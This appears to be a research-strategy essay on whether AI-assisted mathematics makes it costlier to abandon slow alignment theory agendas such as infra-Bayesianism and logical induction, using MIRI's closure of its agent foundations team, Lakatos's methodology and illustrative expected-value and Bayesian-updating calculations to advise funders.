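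There may be more than one deadline. Davidmanheim argued in a comment on Nesov's post that AI of roughly human ability could arrive soon while superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could still take a long time. Aligning the first wouldn't necessarily make the second safe. A theory that comes too late for the first might still help with the second, if people could still act on it.

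### What a pause or slower releases would change

A pause in capabilities research postpones the deadline and lets theorists keep working, which helps serial work most. In the middle row, where capabilities progress twice as fast, a two-year pause would turn a result that is 1.1 years late into one that is 0.9 years early.

If a pause stops companies from training stronger models, theorists will have only the current ones to work with. This would set back the middle-row theory very little, since AI's share of the work takes less than a month, but it would do more to set back an idea that needs a proof current models can't produce.

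In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to slow down without fixing a date. Companies would adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. They would then have a commercial reason to pay for research that helps them reach the milestone, because it would also help them build their next model. ARC's estimators, which are meant to predict how a network behaves, might count as such research, but logical induction almost certainly wouldn't.

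In Anthropic's response to the proposal, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so a company could stay under the limit and still make its finished models more capable. The deadline would then move less than the limit suggests.

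Agreement on slowing down also doesn't guarantee that anyone will. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, while METR was finding that Anthropic had sped up.

Slowing releases without slowing development would help much less. If companies kept training stronger models but held them back for an extra six months, their capabilities research would continue as before, while outside theorists would be using older tools. The middle-row theory would lose at most six months, and probably less, because people could keep working on the definitions in the meantime. For a theory that AI could finish in eight months, the same delay could mean missing a deadline a year away.

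The takeoff post suggests the reverse arrangement, in which a company uses each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Companies could also promise a fixed share of their computing power to automated safety research. A month would be long enough for AI to do its whole share of the middle-row theory, at least if the definitions were ready when the month began.

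## Does automation make it costlier to write off a slow agenda early?

Nobody yet knows whether AI will finish a particular theory before its deadline, but funders must decide now whether to keep funding it. If AI systems may soon take over the slow parts, an agenda that looked hopeless in 2020 might deserve another couple of years. The harm done by writing off an agenda too early depends on what people do when they write it off, because some of these steps are much easier to undo than others.

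### Calling an idea false, stopping its funding and losing its people

People can call an idea false or hopeless and later change their minds. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a research programme *progressive* if its successive theories predict new facts, some of which turn out to be true, and *degenerating* if they don't. He insisted that a degenerating programme can recover, and one of his own examples did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Peter Urbach worked closely with him on a 1974 paper arguing that attempts to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment were degenerating. In 1987, James Flynn published evidence of large differences in scores between generations of the same population. Heredity could not explain them, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers. This evidence put the environmental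 programme in the lead.

Stopping an agenda's funding does more damage, but a later grant can repair much of it because theoretical research is cheap. A 2023 survey of alignment agendas, which Gavin helped compile, lists one person with $33,200 working on how to stop AI predictors from manipulating the things they predict. It lists three people with at least $438,000 working on a plan to have an AI system work out its own objective. The same survey lists about $100 million for the computing power alone in OpenAI's Superalignment project.

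A later grant is much less useful if the researchers have moved on. Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. In a mathematical theory, the theorems are explicit. The tacit part probably includes a sense of which definitions are worth trying and memories of why earlier ones failed. When a group breaks up, its members take their tacit knowledge with them, and a new group may need years to rebuild it.

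MIRI's history includes all three acts, or something close to them. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". According to a later MIRI strategy update, he meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. In 2024 the institute closed its agent foundations team. In the discussion of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, a staff member explained that the leadership had too little hope in the work to keep supporting it, but called its existence "net-positive". The leadership was judging how one organisation should spend its money, and nobody had refuted the research.

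Another commenter had drafted an open letter asking MIRI to keep the team, so that its research would be ready if a period of AI-assisted work came. After talking to the researchers, the commenter decided they would be better off in their own organisation, which could raise money and set its agenda independently. That organisation was slow to form. A network called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little, and it seemed the researchers would have to apply separately.

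Abram Demski was one of the researchers who lost their jobs. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) reported that he had spent much of his research time that year on the decision itself, and then on applying for grants and looking for work. He planned to keep studying his main question, which is when one intelligent system can trust another that it can't predict in detail. By 2026 he was working on it with Claude, in the project on trust between logical inductors that he described in *What comes with cheap math?* Others also continued their work. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, which covers the year to November 2025, lists ten outputs under agent foundations and four under Demski's own programme.

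The field lost a team and a good deal of time because of MIRI's decision, but the work continued. That is encouraging, though it depended on a few people who were willing to keep going without a secure income. A theory with only one or two experts could easily lose them.

### When it pays to keep an idea alive

Suppose that an idea is worth 100 units if it succeeds, and that there is a 5% chance that it is sound. Keeping a small group on it for two years costs 2 units. There is a 50% chance that AI will become able to finish it in that time. The expected return on keeping it is

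100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5,

which leaves 0.5 after costs. If nobody ever revives a shelved idea, shelving returns nothing, and keeping the idea alive is better by 0.5. But suppose people would revive half of all shelved ideas anyway once AI could finish them. Shelving then returns 1.25 at no cost, and keeping the idea alive is worse by 0.75.

| Chance that someone finishes a sound idea within two years | Nobody revives shelved ideas | People revive half of them |
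|---|---|---|
| 50%, with AI | Keeping gains 0.5 | Keeping loses 0.75 |
| 5%, without AI | Keeping loses 1.75 | Keeping loses about 1.9 |

With these invented numbers, shelving is the better choice in both cases without AI. If nobody revives shelved ideas, a funder without AI should keep this agenda only if it has more than a 40% chance of being sound. With AI, the threshold falls to 4%. Many slow agendas might have a 4% chance of being sound, but very few have a 40% chance, so automation does make it costlier to write them off early.

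The advantage of keeping an idea alive disappears quickly if other people are likely to revive it. For an idea with a 5% chance of being sound, keeping it alive is worthwhile only if the chance of revival is below 20%. A funder therefore needs to know how often people return to shelved alignment ideas, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Some research can't wait, whatever AI can do later. A commenter on Nesov's post gave the example of ageing, where researchers have to follow slow processes for years and can't later recover the data they didn't collect. Alignment theory has almost no data of that kind, and shelving it mainly risks losing the people who understand it.

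Funders may also rely on one another to maintain a stalled agenda. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analysed a game in which several players choose between a safe option and a risky one that may never pay off. The players experiment too little because they free-ride on one another. Similarly, if two funders each expected the other to maintain a stalled agenda, both would assume a high chance of revival and stop paying, and the real chance would fall towards zero.

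A funder can also preserve an idea without keeping the whole group. Suppose a careful written record costs 0.2 and gives a 40% chance that somebody revives the idea once AI can finish it. The expected return is 1.0, or 0.8 after costs, compared with 0.5 after costs for keeping the group. If the funder also pays one part-time researcher who knows the subject, and this raises the total cost to 0.6 and the chance of revival to 70%, the expected return after costs is 1.15. These chances are guesses too, but the record alone would beat keeping the full group as long as it gave more than a 28% chance of revival.

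A funder who follows this reasoning has to be prepared to get nothing back. Keeping twenty such agendas alive would cost 40 units and return 50 on average. But if the same AI systems could finish either all of them or none, there is about a two-in-three chance that the funder gets nothing. Someone looking back would probably see a list of failures, and could not tell from it whether the decision had been bad.

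### What a silent year tells a funder

When people did all the work, a year without results meant little, because sound ideas often went years without any. With automation, a year without results is stronger evidence against an idea. Keller and Rady's *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits* studies a game in which a risky option produces results at either a good rate or a lower one, and the players don't know which. A player who sees no results should gradually become more pessimistic, and should do so faster when the good rate is higher.

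Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that an agenda is sound. Suppose also that, with AI doing much of the work, a sound agenda has a 70% chance of producing a checkable result within a year, and an unsound one has a 10% chance. The chance that the agenda is sound but produces no checkable result that year is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the chance that it is unsound and produces none is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. After a year without a checkable result, the funder should therefore lower that estimate from 20% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.72), or about 8%.

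Suppose the chances of a result are 10% and 2% with human labour alone. The same calculation gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.784), or about 19%, so a year without a result barely lowers the funder's estimate from 20%. Without AI, it would take about 13 such years to bring the estimate down to 8%.

AI makes it more worthwhile to wait for a slow agenda to produce results, but it also shortens the time anyone can reasonably wait.

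How informative the silence is depends on the state of the agenda and on what counts as a result.

| Situation | Sound agenda shows a result | Unsound agenda shows a result | Chance of soundness after a silent year | Chance after a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 10% | 2% | 19% | 56% |
| AI works on precise problems | 70% | 10% | 8% | 64% |
| AI only doubles the pace | 20% | 4% | 17% | 56% |
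| AI also makes results easy for unsound agendas | 70% | 60% | 16% | 23% |

Africa expected AI to roughly double the pace of formalization. So a year without results should count more heavily against infra-Bayesianism, which is ready for AI to work on, than against ARC's plan for detecting abnormal mechanisms, which isn't. ARC's defenders can fairly ask for more patience, but they can't also argue that AI is about to greatly speed up their progress.

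In the last row, an agenda produces results whether or not it is sound. Demski describes how this could happen. An impressive mathematical model used to be some evidence that the economist who published it had thought hard about the subject, but now a person can produce one without doing so. If a funder accepts any new theorem as a result, even a productive year raises the agenda's chance of being sound only from 20% to 23%. For a productive year to be stronger evidence, the results have to be ones that would be hard to produce with an unsound agenda.

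A year without results is also weak evidence against an agenda if nobody tried it. In 2026 most stalled agendas had few people and no claim on a company's AI systems, so an outsider could easily mistake neglect for failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that anyone used AI on the agenda during the year, and that otherwise people worked on it at the old rate. A year without results then lowers the 20% to about 14%. A funder who wants stronger evidence has to pay for someone to try the agenda with AI.

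### How "AI will rescue it" can protect any agenda

Defenders of a failing agenda can always answer that the AI systems weren't good enough yet. They can say this about every model that fails, whether their theory is sound or hopeless. This answer is also consistent with the suspicion that theorists believe AI will rescue their work because they want to keep their jobs.

Lakatos would not have objected in principle to defending a stalled agenda by saying that the next model will manage it. Similarly, when a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newton's followers kept the laws of motion and looked for another body whose gravity could be pulling it. But that led to a new prediction that astronomers could check. The defence of a stalled agenda is acceptable if its proponents say which problem the next model will solve and by when; otherwise they are only postponing the deadline.

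The rescue argument also becomes weaker each time somebody uses it and the idea remains unfinished. Take the idea with a 5% chance of being sound and, if it is sound, a 50% chance that AI could finish it within two years. Suppose nobody has finished it by then. An unsound idea was certain to remain unfinished, and a sound one had a 50% chance of doing so, so the chance that the idea is sound falls to about 2.6%. Another two years on the same terms would return about 1.3 for a cost of 2, so the funder should stop. Defenders might reply that AI never became capable enough, so the failure isn't evidence against their idea. They may be right, but then their forecast about AI was wrong, and they need a better reason to expect 50% next time.

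AI can also make a failing agenda look busy. Lakatos criticised the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's long effort to build a logic of scientific evidence. Carnap began by asking how facts can partly confirm a theory. His attempts raised smaller problems, which raised smaller ones still, and he solved enough of them for the programme to seem healthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it ended with technical papers about drawing coloured balls out of an urn. Lakatos accepted that researchers may end up solving a different problem from the one they started with, provided the new one is more interesting, but Carnap's problems had mostly come from his own earlier attempts.

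Carnap's work drifted only as fast as he and his colleagues could work. An AI system given a theory of logical inductors could prove a thousand more theorems about them in a week, each answering a question raised by the one before. People who run such a project should regularly ask how many of the solved problems anyone would have cared about before the project began.

### Agreeing in advance what would count against an idea

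Four precautions would prevent most of this, and none would take many resources. Infra-Bayesianism, whose first working agent can't yet handle a changing state, can serve as an example.

- **A dated prediction.** Its supporters could predict that by the end of 2027 an infra-Bayesian agent will handle environments whose state changes, and will lose less reward in the worst case than ordinary learners do. A sceptic should choose the environments.
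- **A precise problem list.** Ten open statements in Lean would be enough to start with, each with a sentence on what would follow if it were true and what would follow if it were false. Any statement for which nobody can write that sentence should come off the list.
- **A modest AI trial.** At $100 to $1,000 for each attempt, the rough price of OpenAI's October results, five attempts at each of the ten statements would cost $5,000 to $50,000. That is less than many researchers' salaries for a year.
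- **A result that counts against the idea.** Supporters and sceptics could agree that they will both lower their estimates if no agent passes the test by the date, or if someone proves that the necessary computation grows too fast for any realistic problem.

The trial needs a comparison, or its failure will be hard to interpret. The organisers could give the same model some solved problems of similar difficulty from work published after its training data ended. If the model solves most of those and none of the infra-Bayesian ones, the infra-Bayesian problems are probably the cause. If it fails at both sets, the model's limitations are the more likely cause, which justifies giving the agenda's supporters some more time.

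Demski's project with Claude was a useful trial of this modest kind, but it had no dated prediction and no agreed result that would have ended it. That is normal for exploratory research, but a funder can't use such a project to choose between agendas.

Logical induction is harder to test because it makes so few predictions about practical matters. Supporters could build a fast approximation and hold a forecasting contest in which it and a language model assign probabilities to the same few hundred unsettled mathematical statements. AI systems now settle such statements quickly enough that the organisers might be able to score the contest within a year. If the approximation did no better than the language model, this would count against logical induction as a practical tool, but it would be much weaker evidence against its value as a way of thinking about reasoning.

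Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend posed a dilemma about what should follow a failed test. If scientists should then abandon the programme and funders should stop paying for it, they will sometimes kill one that was about to recover. If nobody is obliged to do anything, the test seems to have no purpose. Lakatos replied that philosophers should appraise programmes without telling scientists or funders what to do. He allowed researchers to persist with a degenerating programme as long as they openly admitted its failures.

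Funders have to allocate money as well as appraise agendas, but distinguishing between kinds of verdict resolves most of the dilemma. After a failed test, a funder can end the main grant and still pay for a record of the work and a few days a month of an expert's time. The agenda would lose nearly all its funding but keep most of its chance of recovery. This doesn't help if the agenda's experts will only work as part of a full team, and a funder with very little money might reasonably refuse even the small payment.

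### Paying for judgement instead of execution

Based on his forecast of which research tasks AI will take over, Africa advises funders to stop paying for routine technical execution. He would instead fund formalization, open-ended technical work, researchers with good taste, and tools that let those researchers direct more AI labour. He has low confidence in some of this, including the advice to hire many such researchers.

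Events since March support the part about execution. ARC's researchers regretted spending a person-year on a precise problem that a model could soon work on. Execution also matters less when deciding whether to keep or shelve an idea. The cheapest way to preserve the idea is to pay somebody who understands it, and also paying a programmer to build its next prototype adds little if AI can build it.

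But AI overtook Africa's forecast for mathematical proof within months, and it could also overtake his forecast that judgement won't be substantially automated before late 2027. He acknowledges this possibility, suggesting that taste may turn out to be reasoning and search that people do intuitively. A grant that pays for five years of someone's judgement carries more of this risk than a one-year grant.

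Funders also have trouble recognising good judgement. The safety researchers who scored proposals for Baig and colleagues often disagreed even about experiments, so a funder who tries to pay for taste in theory may end up paying for reputation. People with a reputation in a stalled agenda usually got it by working on that agenda, so Africa's advice could shift funding towards the ideas that most need an outside check. Dated predictions would help here too, because a record of correct ones is better evidence of judgement than seniority.

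It would also be a mistake to cut funding for execution so far that nobody runs the tests. Outsiders learned more about infra-Bayesian theory's prospects from the first infra-Bayesian agent, which newcomers built, than they would have from another paper of theorems. AI could probably write much of that code now, but somebody still has to choose the environments, notice when the comparison is unfair and publish an embarrassing result. Newcomers may be the right people to fund for this work, since they have less to lose and it is one way for them to develop their own judgement.

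### What to write down before people leave

Alignment researchers have kept poor records of what they gave up. Gavin complained in 2023 that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning no shared knowledge of which agendas people had abandoned, why they had abandoned them, or which agendas had only changed their names. He also said the live agendas had changed completely in five years. The 2025 edition of the survey tracks work that didn't pan out and lists agendas known to be inactive under the heading "Graveyard". But each entry got only about two hours of work, which is enough to record that an agenda ended but rarely enough to explain what its researchers had learned.

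A record that would let a stranger, or an AI system, take up a shelved agenda needs more than its published papers:

- the original concern in plain words, beside each formal definition that tries to capture it
- the definitions and methods that people tried and dropped, with the counterexample that defeated each one
- the open problems, stated as precisely as possible, with a note of which ones would settle whether the agenda can work
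- the known gaps between the theory and real AI systems
- the reason for stopping, such as lack of money, a missing definition or real doubt about the idea, and what change would justify starting again
- the names of people who are willing to answer questions

Someone who finds an abandoned theory in 2028 will want to know whether its researchers stopped because they ran out of money or because they lost hope, and won't find the answer in the papers. MIRI did better than most, because its staff said publicly that they lacked hope in the work and that they had not shown it to be wrong. Demski found highly secretive research at MIRI discouraging, and thinks secrecy slows research by removing feedback. If a group stops funding secret work and its members leave, the idea is also lost, because nobody else has anything to revive.

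The folder that Demski released is a good model. It includes raw conversations, recorded meetings, and a list of the theory's known gaps, which can serve as a to-do list. He asked others who join in to share whole transcripts so that each reader can summarize the parts that matter to them. Recordings may preserve some tacit knowledge, because people thinking aloud explain why they dislike an approach in ways they would never put in a paper. An AI system could also interview departing researchers about each thing they dropped, which would take a few hours of their time.

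The 2025 survey shows how easily mistakes get into a record. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose work it covered, reported that three of the listed outputs had titles matching no real paper, although the links were correct, and that the listed critique of the company's work did not seem to exist. An AI system that trusted such an entry might spend time answering an objection that nobody had made.

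The best check on a record is to have someone use it while its authors are still available. The authors could hold back one known result, give everything else to a newcomer or an AI model, and ask for a proof of that result and an explanation of why an earlier definition failed. Wherever the newcomer or model gets stuck, the record is missing something that the authors can still add.
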